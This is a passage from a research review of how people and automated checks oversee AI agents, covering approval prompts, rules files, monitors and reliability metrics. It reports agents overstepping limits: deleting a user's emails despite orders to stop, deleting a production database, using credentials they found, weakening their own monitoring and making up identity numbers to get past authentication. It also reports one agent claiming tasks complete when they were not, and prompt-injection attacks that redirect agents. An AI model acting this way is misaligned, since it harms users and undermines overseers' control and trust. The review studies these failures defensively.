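Participants saw each action described in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each action. For another 44 participants, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 first wrote a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule either allowed such actions, required asking each time, or prohibited them.

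| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model in the second group correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who still approved nearly half of them. This kind of review therefore depends on how well people judge the actions referred to them.

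Standing rules still left most decisions to prompts in the middle of a task, when people are presumably less firm than when they set rules calmly in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Some of these participants also changed their minds. Before the task, Yan asked everyone about similar situations, such as an assistant that decides to read private messages. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had said the assistant should never do such a thing and was later asked to approve it. They approved it in 24 of those cases. No necessary action required private information, so "never" would have been an easy rule to keep for it, but 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

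Yan can't explain why people who had written rules approved more. Those who chose "never" dropped out of the later prompts, which would leave more permissive people to answer them, but the rules group still stopped the least in the table's first row, which also counts everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps having rules in place made people feel safe enough to relax. More than half of the rules group was recruited in a later round that assigned everyone to standing rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random. The gap was slightly larger, though, among those who joined in the first round. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable.

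Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company that tested its permission system only by asking users how they felt would have found nothing wrong with the standing rules.

### Why the two results differ

The number of prompts explains little of the gap between 13.6% and 60%. Yan's participants answered at most 18, so they had less time to tire than many of Anthropic's testers, but the testers caught only about 17% of harmful actions even early on.

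A bigger difference is how often the bad actions appeared. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so anyone paying attention soon learned to expect it. Anthropic's testers encountered only one dangerous command in a whole session. In experiments with simulated X-ray images of luggage, people missed a larger share of weapons when weapons were rare. Harmful actions in real use are probably even rarer than one per session.

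The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers were there to get coding done, and each prompt interrupted them. Research on automation has long found that people monitor a machine less closely when they have other work to do. Even people with nothing else to do get worse at monitoring over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they were missing more of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces part of the idea of a "human in the loop" to aviation, and points out that today's agents make the same person both user and overseer.

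The wording of a request also matters, since a shell command may be obscure even to a programmer, while anyone can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six harmful requests. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then ask to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

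Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The first briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the call, and the third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them in one statement, which explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.

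The table lists these results with the others. The last column gives the average value per action in the earlier example, where letting the agent act without asking is worth −1.02 and refusing everything is worth 0.

| Test | Bad actions stopped | Good actions approved | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | Not reported | −0.75 at best |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | −0.20 |
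| Hossain and colleagues, exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | +0.02 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | +0.21 |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | +0.36 |
| Yan, every action | 59.6% | 94.1% | +0.11 |
| Yan, model decides when to ask | 53.9% | 96.9% | +0.03 |

Hossain's volunteers fell below the 51% threshold when given a short description and rose above it when given more information. This is encouraging for human approval, because designers can change a prompt far more easily than they can change people. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Connecting those facts may have helped further, but the gain was too uncertain to rule out no effect. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 whether or not the facts were connected.

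Better prompts also take longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the stated consequence. A hundred of the longer prompts would take almost an hour, so they are practical only if the agent seldom asks for approval. Also, half of the requests in this test were harmful, which would have kept the volunteers alert.

The stakes can't explain much of the gap, since nobody in either August experiment had anything to lose. Real stakes might make people more attentive, but deadlines at work might make them less so. The results did depend on what the researchers counted as a bad action. In Yan's first group, 30 of 34 participants approved the call to the airport, and many may have found it helpful. If that call is excluded, the group stopped about 68% of the overreach. The average in the table also weights every mistake equally, though an unwanted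 $12 insurance policy is much less serious than a deleted database.

Reasonable people also disagree about which actions are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had reviewers label 125 agent actions, chosen to be difficult, as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent carelessness in such experiments may therefore be disagreement about what is risky.

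### What developers do at work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but we can't tell from this rate alone whether they review the actions carefully, or at all. Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking reflexively. If harmful actions are rare, a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything. In the earlier example, a perfect judge would approve 98% of actions.

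Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and users evidently read them and have opinions about them. But many of these rejections are probably requests for a better approach, so we can't conclude from this figure that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and similarly found that they cared more about an agent's overall direction than about details. When asked why they intervene, 65% mentioned an agent that had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, 51% mentioned changes beyond the request, and only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

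In the same survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code. It was higher among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among the rest (43%). That difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use might have led people both to hear of more problems and to approve more. Developers who checked the changed lines in files did tend to review the riskiest actions more closely.

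For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, nearly half (47.7%) believed they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the agent kept asking for similar permissions and "after that, I stopped caring". In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

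In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People probably overstate their own care in surveys, but if these respondents do what they say, they would catch a higher share of dangerous commands than their attention to an average prompt suggests. Anthropic's testers showed little sign of this, but they had less reason to worry about what they might delete.

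People who check an agent's work can still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers worked with an agent that sometimes produced code with a silent defect, which passes the project's automatic checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study of this kind with 36 participants. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular problem, so they missed silent defects while feeling confident.

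### From approving to interrupting

Many developers remove some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules are as broad as the `python` rules written by some Codex users at OpenAI. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

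Experienced users rely more on automatic approval, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action.

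The data also fit other interpretations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer click "no", so they would sometimes interrupt the agent instead. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include preventing harm.

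Interrupting an agent can stop it from spending an afternoon on the wrong design, but like a stop button, it comes too late to prevent a deletion that takes seconds.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some described real losses, and others described attacks or weaknesses that could cause them. The researchers counted user review as one of the causes in 105 of the reports.

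In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the harmful action before it ran. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. The two groups overlap, which leaves about 25 reports where the user had prompts but couldn't tell from them what would happen. One prompt asked to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains.

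The reports can't provide a catch rate because people seldom write publicly about deletions they prevented. They do show how fatigue can cause damage without anyone misjudging a prompt. Users get tired of answering prompts and turn them off, and later a harmful action runs without one. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure this because its testers had to answer every prompt.

Zhong and colleagues propose reviewing effects instead of commands. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes to files in a temporary area, where the user can see which files the agent has changed or deleted before accepting or discarding the changes. The system still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and users had fewer decisions to make. YoloFS protects only files on the user's own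 computer, so it wouldn't have saved the remote branches.

### Asking less often

If attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. In Turan's model, where a reviewer tires with every request, safety first rises as the agent refers more actions to the reviewer, then falls. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before a malicious one. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits the model's main assumption, but Turan presents the model's results as a reason to run a study with people, and the best number of requests is still unknown.

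*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing when an agent should pause within a task so a person can check its work. When people find a mistake, they typically search for the first wrong step, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. Late checks make this take longer, but frequent checks also take up the person's time, so the method chooses the pauses that minimise the expected total time. In the paper's shopping task, for instance, the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time. The chance of getting all eight right was 0.875⁸, or about 34%, so someone who waited until the end would usually find a mistake.

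In a test with 48 people, pausing for checks during the task reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% preferred this to a single check at the end. The pauses saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early, but the task took slightly longer with them when the mistake came late. Each check took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to review.

These checkpoints are a good way to keep an agent on course, but Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not how many harmful actions people caught. Nearly every trial contained a mistake, and redoing some steps could fix every mistake. An agent has to pause immediately before an irreversible action, regardless of the checkpoint schedule.

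### A trial on developers' own projects

None of these experiments tested people doing work they cared about, where harmful actions were rare and the number of prompts was ordinary. A better trial would recruit developers who already use a coding agent and, with their consent, plant an occasional harmful request in their normal work. The harness would show the request but never run it, as in Anthropic's study.

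The researchers would randomly assign some developers to get a prompt for nearly every command, and others only for the few that are hard to undo. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would see the raw command, and the other half would see a plain statement of its effects, such as "This deletes four branches from the team's server, two of which contain work by other people." The planted request would have to come at a random point to measure fatigue properly. The trial should also record how many good actions people refuse, how long they take, and how many turn the prompts off altogether.

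Some of the planted requests should be obviously dangerous. Others should be harmful only because of something the developer knows, such as that a colleague is coming back on Monday to finish an old branch. An automated reviewer would judge the same requests. Anthropic's results suggest that it would do better than developers on the obvious dangers, but nobody has yet compared them on requests that depend on what the developer knows, which supporters of human approval care about most.

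Such a trial would need almost 400 planted requests in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standards. Ideally, each developer would get only one, because people who had already found one would start looking for the next. The four combinations would therefore require about 1,600 developers, roughly 50% more than Anthropic recruited. A company with millions of users could easily find that many.

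## Can the limits that matter be written down in advance?

Supporters of fixed rules want limits that hold even when nobody is paying attention. Fixed rules can provide them only if a team can state the important limits before the agent starts. Many teams already try to do this by putting instructions such as "never push to main" in a prompt or a rules file. But an agent may not follow the instruction, and if someone turns it into a rule that the harness enforces, the rule may not capture what the team meant.

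### Instructions that nothing enforces

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri pre-registered the study by publishing the hypotheses and analysis code before the first run, so that nobody could later switch to a measure that made the results look better.

Three of the agents also did tasks that tempted them to cross a boundary. In some, a service refused the agent's request, but an older route marked "do not use" would have completed the job. Others involved a destructive administrator command, a planted instruction to send the agent's access token to a certain address, or a file that recommended a made-up software package. The agents did each task with no rules file, with the rules file plus one rule about that boundary, and with a neutral file with no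 checkable rules. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts. In some runs, a gate that used no model blocked forbidden requests to the service and logged them.

An agent tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode was the agent in all five, and the gate blocked every attempt. In the 60 runs with the neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary four times.

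These results are good evidence for the gate but little evidence about the rules file. The four crossings came from agents that had never read the file. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file ran only behind the gate at three of the four boundaries, so nobody knows how often the file alone would have stopped them. There were also only 15 runs per boundary for each kind of file, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set as the minimum for a verdict. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a rate of 3 in 45 from 2 in 45 would take roughly 1,700 runs in each group.

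The file may have changed one behavior, the use of credentials that agents found for themselves. In all five runs of the destructive-command task without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. The file told agents never to use a credential they hadn't been given for the task. With it, no found token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Other studies suggest that written instructions have a strong influence. In Yang and colleagues' study, agents stayed within the limits once each request stated them. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu on outdated instruction files, in which one added sentence raised the share of choices where agents followed the existing code instead of the file from 4.2% to 91.4%.

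But even when written rules strongly influence an agent, it still breaks many of them. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) gave an agent 300 programming tasks with a rules file drawn from each project's own documentation. The finished work broke none of the checked rules in 67.0% of tasks. This rose to 88.3% when Sharma turned the rules into checks that ran while the agent worked and told it what it had broken. Sharma used the same checks to score the results, which favours the second figure. Some of the violations may also have been false alarms, because human reviewers agreed with about 83% of a sample of problems that the checks found in existing code.

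Results were worse in customer service. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an agent an airline's written policy, and the agent broke it in 66.3% of the calls that changed a booking or other record. The agent ran on a small open-weight model, and stronger models would probably do better.

### An inbox and a database

An instruction can also disappear partway through a task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that it kept going despite repeated commands to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

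Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. The real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the conversation, and Yue believes the instruction was lost then. Afterwards the agent reported that it had saved the requirement to its memory as a hard rule, but that rule would still be text for a model to read.

An approval point in the harness would have worked whatever the compacted conversation contained, because the harness would have checked each delete call. Since Yue only wanted suggestions, allowing the agent to read emails but not delete them would have been even simpler.

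Enforced limits can also fail if someone sets them too loosely. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that sells AI tools for building software, deleted a production database, which holds a running product's live data. Wang, Li and Tian attribute this to a sandbox configuration that let the agent write to production systems during development work. An agent may also weaken the safeguards around it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them.

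A limit that matters must be enforced by something the agent can't alter. Whether people can write such limits well enough is a separate question.

### One sentence, several meanings

An enforced rule needs one definite meaning, but ordinary sentences often have several. Dhuri found this by accident in the study's routine programming tasks. One line of the rules file said that payment calls and anything else a program might retry must require a unique key. The key prevents the same payment from going through twice. Another line told agents to implement exactly what each task asked, and the tasks didn't mention keys.

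Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete when fewer than half of these tests passed. Its reading was still reasonable, because a third line told agents to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. To put the rule in a gate, someone would have had to decide in advance which calls needed a key.

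The airline's rule about asking customers to confirm changes was similarly open to interpretation. The agent's violation rate was 66.3% under a stricter reading and 36.8% under a looser one. Somebody has to choose between these readings before a gate can enforce the rule.

### What built-in controls can enforce

Even a clearly written rule may not match any control the harness offers. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to find out how often this happens. A program picked out 4,661 lines with words such as "never" and "must", and a model identified 870 of them as security rules. The model then judged whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each rule without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 lines.

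Under the strictest standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including any conditions, without also blocking many safe actions. Only 4.4% of the rules had such a control. The model's own, more generous judgement was that 16.6% did.

Claude Code's built-in controls can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command, but not "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they can't check what a commit contains. Instructions with conditions are also hard to enforce. One file allowed `npm publish`, which releases a software package to the public, only "when cutting a release". A permission rule can block the command or require approval every time, but it can't detect whether a release is under way.

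Not all of the other 95.6% of rules need a judge. A program that scans commits for passwords is ordinary code, but Yan didn't count it because the developer would have to add it. The model estimated that added code could check 51.3% of the 870 rules, that 20.8% needed open-ended judgement, and that 11.4% depended on information the harness couldn't get. Taken at face value, these figures mean that code could enforce about two-thirds of the rules. But nobody checked this breakdown, and Yan warns against treating it as an estimate of what extra code could achieve.

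The study has other limits. Its search for rule words found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and most of the projects were small and recent. It also didn't measure whether teams enforced their rules somewhere else, such as on the code server.

### Rules written by models

Models could write much of the code if more rules need it. Wang, Li and Tian doubt that this works well enough. They take the 70.96% recall of AgentSpec's model-written robot rules to mean that nearly 30% of the necessary constraints were missing. That overstates the result, since the figure counts dangerous cases rather than missing rules. The AgentSpec paper, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, also describes the result confusingly. It reports that the same rules stopped 95.56% of the risky cases but calls that figure precision, which normally means the share of blocked cases that were really dangerous.

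One faulty rule was meant to keep unsuitable objects off a stove burner, but its code failed to block a kettle full of wine. For a self-driving car, the model turned a requirement to slow down in fog or rain into a speed limit that applied only in the fast lane. Such rules look finished, and a gate will enforce them as written, including the errors.

*NOMOS* deals with some of these mistakes by having ordinary code check every rule that a model proposes. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that authenticate the user, so the agent could never have started. Only 10 of the 79 rules proposed for the airline passed the checks, as did only 5 of the 53 proposed for an online shop.

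With the surviving rules in a gate, the airline agent's violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed something, and the shop agent's fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. These large improvements cover only the parts of the policy that the researchers could express as checks.

In a banking test, a sensible rule proved both too strict and too loose. The rule let the agent pay only people whom the user had named or who appeared in the user's transaction history. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacks, it let the agent send the money the attacker had asked for to somebody the user had paid before.

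Software can check whether a rule works, but it's harder to check whether the rule has the right meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) had a model translate 714 sentences of written policy into a formal language. Standard software from NIST accepted every translated statement and applied the rules correctly to all 390 test requests. But only about 44% of the sentences had translations that exactly matched the reference version. Some of the differences may not matter, but the software couldn't identify the ones that did.

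### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Some limits concern the combined result of several actions. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, a gate that checked only the tool and the recipient would have let the agent send the auditor the raw rows.

Even the volunteers who saw a plain statement of the consequence approved 22 of the 80 harmful requests that depended on earlier steps, and 7 of the 40 that were recognisable from the request alone. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that needs neither a person nor a further model call to check an action. It works as follows:

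1. It records each call that the agent makes, including the exact arguments and effects. It ignores the agent's own account of its work.
2. When the agent writes a file, the monitor records everything the agent used to make it. A report made from raw invoices keeps that label even if the agent renames it.
3. Before a consequential action, it compares the likely result with the user's restriction. It answers "allowed", "violation", or "unknown" if the record is incomplete.

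The researchers gave the monitor 120 actions that would break the user's restriction. It caught 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and answered "unknown" for six. Out of 120 harmless actions, it wrongly flagged five and answered "unknown" for two. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor caught 69 with its full record of those steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of what had accumulated.

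In a separate test, the monitor acted as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. One agent, which ran on Llama-3.1-8B, carried out harmful actions in 52 of 120 attacked runs without the gate and 6 of 120 with it. It completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without the gate and 100 with it. A second agent, on another small model, had similar results.

In the earlier example, where 2% of actions are harmful, a gate with the monitor's error rates from the first test would be worth about +0.81 per action, compared with +0.36 for the volunteers who saw the stated consequence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the monitor and the volunteers judged different cases, and the monitor had a complete record. With part of the record withheld, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking every unknown cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

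Still, the experiment is good evidence that fixed rules can cover more than single commands, provided somebody has stated the restriction and the harness records the relevant facts. *Sapien* (2026) generalises the idea with a language for rules about whole sequences of tool calls. A call may run only if the sequence so far, including that call, could still become one that the policy allows. Even this language leaves room for judgement, because some conditions are plain English sentences that a model evaluates, and some parts of a policy can stay blank until the agent is working.

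### Rules that people leave open

Many users also prefer to leave decisions open. In Yan's earlier experiment on everyday tasks, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 standing rules. This was often reasonable because every category except private information contained both necessary actions and overreach. "Never" would have blocked something the user needed, and "allow" would have permitted the overreach.

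Narrower categories might persuade people to commit themselves, but then they would have more rules to write. Somebody must also decide which categories each of the agent's tools belongs to. Yan had a model do this for 100 tools it hadn't seen before. Its labels matched people's labels for a tool's main kind of action 90% of the time, and for the complete set of kinds 69% of the time. The model used only the tool's description, so it couldn't distinguish between deleting a duplicate file and deleting the only copy.

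### Choosing between a rule and a judge

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) suggests criteria for deciding which limits to enforce while an agent works. The harness should be able to detect the relevant facts before the agent acts, the rule should be precise, and applying it should take little social or ethical judgement. Enforcement is most urgent when a later review would come too late.

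Koch applies these criteria to an agent that buys supplies. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" is suitable, because the harness can look up the vendor. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" isn't, because people would have to decide what is fair. Koch hasn't tested the criteria on working agents, but they agree well with the evidence above. The table applies them to several limits.

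| Limit | What a check needs to know | Best way to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a branch on the team's server | What the command will delete | Fixed rule, preferably on the server |
| Get approval for purchases above €5,000 | The total price | Fixed rule that calls a person |
| Send the auditor summary totals only | What the attachment was made from | Fixed rule, if the record is complete |
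| Never put secrets in logs | Which text is secret | Scanner for known formats, and a model for the rest |
| Delete only branches that nobody needs | Colleagues' plans | Someone who knows the plans |
| Rank suppliers fairly | What fairness requires | People, with regular audits |

Limiting an agent to deleting only unneeded branches is urgent, but the limit is hard to define. A fixed rule can't determine whether a colleague still needs a branch, but it can detect a command that would delete one and block it until somebody responds. This is often the best use of a fixed rule when a decision needs judgement.

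A team could test a doubtful limit on its own records. It would collect a few hundred past actions to which the limit might apply and add some that clearly break it. Several people who know the project would then independently label each action as acceptable or not, first with only the information a gate would have and later with the full background.

If they mostly agree the first time, the limit is probably suitable for a fixed rule. If they agree only after learning the background, the gate needs that background too, or the decision should go to someone who has it. If they still disagree, the team hasn't agreed on what the limit means, and an automated reviewer can't decide that for them.

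The team should then write a rule using half of the cases and test the rule, an automated reviewer, and a person on the other half. It should count the harmful actions each one misses and the harmless ones each one blocks. Yu and colleagues already do part of this by replaying old runs through new rules. In one replay, a rule that had passed all their other checks refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly.

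## How guardrail design changes reliability

A guardrail can stop an agent from doing its job, as would have happened with the rule that refused 95.9% of calls to one tool. A guardrail can also save a task by catching a mistake in time. An average success rate hides much of this because it doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again at a task it has completed once.

### Eight successes in a row

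Companies usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes on one try. An airline that gets the same kind of request thousands of times also needs to know whether the agent will handle it correctly every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

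In τ-bench, the agent serves a customer played by another model. It has tools for changing bookings or orders and must follow a written policy. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a polite conversation that ends in the wrong refund counts as a failure. To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains no failure:

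pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent passes four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so its pass^2 on that task is 60%.

A similar-looking metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works, but not refunds or deletions, where every attempt has real effects.

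GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try and about 25% on every one of eight tries. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so the agent must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

This difference affects which guardrails can help. Imagine two agents that both succeed 90% of the time. One always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on a tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%, and its owner can send the tenth kind to a person. The other fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the task, so its pass^8 is 43%. Restricting which tasks it may do would not help, so someone or something has to check each result.

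### How consistent agents are in 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task from τ-bench and GAIA five times. GAIA's questions require web browsing and work with files. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on GAIA.

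One of their measures is outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that always fails a task is at least predictable, so people can learn not to give it that task. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

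Some of the apparent unreliability in older results came from the benchmark. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on these, but consistency didn't reliably improve, so wrong answer keys can't be the main reason agents are inconsistent.

Newer models are also inconsistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran agents five times on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 moved to a different band of results over the five runs, including 21 of the 43 passes by Claude Fable 5.1. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found uneven reliability even on elementary prompts, and one basic mistake can make an agent fail a longer task.

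Results also vary widely between domains. In November 2026, the top score on airline tasks in OpenRouter's ranking for *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, was 80.0%. A newer set of banking tasks requires the agent to find the bank's policies itself. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), published results for frontier models on these tasks are around 25% on one try. The best models reach only about 40% even when the prompt includes the documents they need.

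The leaderboard of CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants, shows why one try isn't enough to choose a model. GPT-5.2 scores 68% on a single try and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 67%, but when a task counts only if the model passes it three times in a row, GPT-5.2 drops to 53% and Opus 4.6 only to 58%. Ambiguous requests make consistency harder. Opus 4.6 passed 80% of the basic tasks three times in a row, but only 46% of the tasks that required it to resolve an ambiguous request.

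How much reliability an agent needs depends on what happens when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works unattended. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes reliability together with the limits that support it. Its example profile covers an agent that examines alerts about possible financial crime, and calls it reliable only for reading, analysing, drafting and recommending on certain retail alerts, and only if an analyst approves before anyone closes a case.

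### Errors over a long task

If a task takes 20 steps, each step has a 2% chance of an error, and any error ruins the result, the agent succeeds 0.98²⁰ of the time, or 67%. A check that catches 80% of the errors and lets the agent repair them cuts the error rate to 0.4% per step and raises the success rate to 0.996²⁰, or 92%. The effect on repeated success is much larger, with the chance of completing eight such tasks in a row rising from 4% to 53%.

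All of this improvement comes from the repairs. If the check ends the run whenever it catches an error, instead of repairing it, the success rate stays at 67%. The check stops the agent at its first error in about 27% of runs and misses the first error in the remaining 7% or so. As we would expect from Schneider's work on monitors, this prevents a lot of possible harm but doesn't increase the number of tasks completed.

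| Share of caught errors that the agent repairs | Success on one 20-step task | Success on eight in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 4% |
| 20% | 71% | 7% |
| 50% | 79% | 14% |
| All | 92% | 53% |

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never notices its own mistakes. Real agents notice some of their mistakes, so without a check they are probably more reliable than the first row shows.

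How often agents recover after a block therefore matters, and one study found that they rarely do. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open-weight models on τ-bench, each supervised by a verifier, which was the same model with a different prompt. When the verifier rejected an action, it explained why, and the agent could try again up to three times. The verifier intervened against forbidden actions in up to 94% of runs. But at most 21% of the runs with an intervention succeeded, and almost none did on the complex retail tasks. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that users pay for.

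In most settings, fewer than 5% of runs completed the task without breaking a rule. In many of the violations, the agent made up a customer's identity number to get past an authentication step. The loop's design also contributed, because the harness ran the agent's last proposal if the verifier kept rejecting it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites the result as a reason to check whole plans instead of single actions, but notes that nobody has independently replicated it.

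Larger models may recover better. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds another path after a block. The tasks also differ, since a coding agent can often reach the same result by another route, whereas a customer-service agent that lacks an identity number has to ask the customer for it.

### When a check blocks something harmless

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its March test. Over 200 checked actions, the chance of at least one false block is

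1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so 55% of such runs would meet one. If a false block ended the run, fewer than half of these runs could finish even if the agent did everything right. If the agent gets a refusal and can try something else, the average cost is 0.8 extra attempts per run. Anthropic chose this second design partly for that reason. With its fast filter alone, which blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, the same run would meet 17 false blocks on average.

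Many sessions are shorter than this, and many actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, include a block of any kind. Even if all of those blocks were false, a false-block rate of 0.4% would imply only about 26 checked actions per session.

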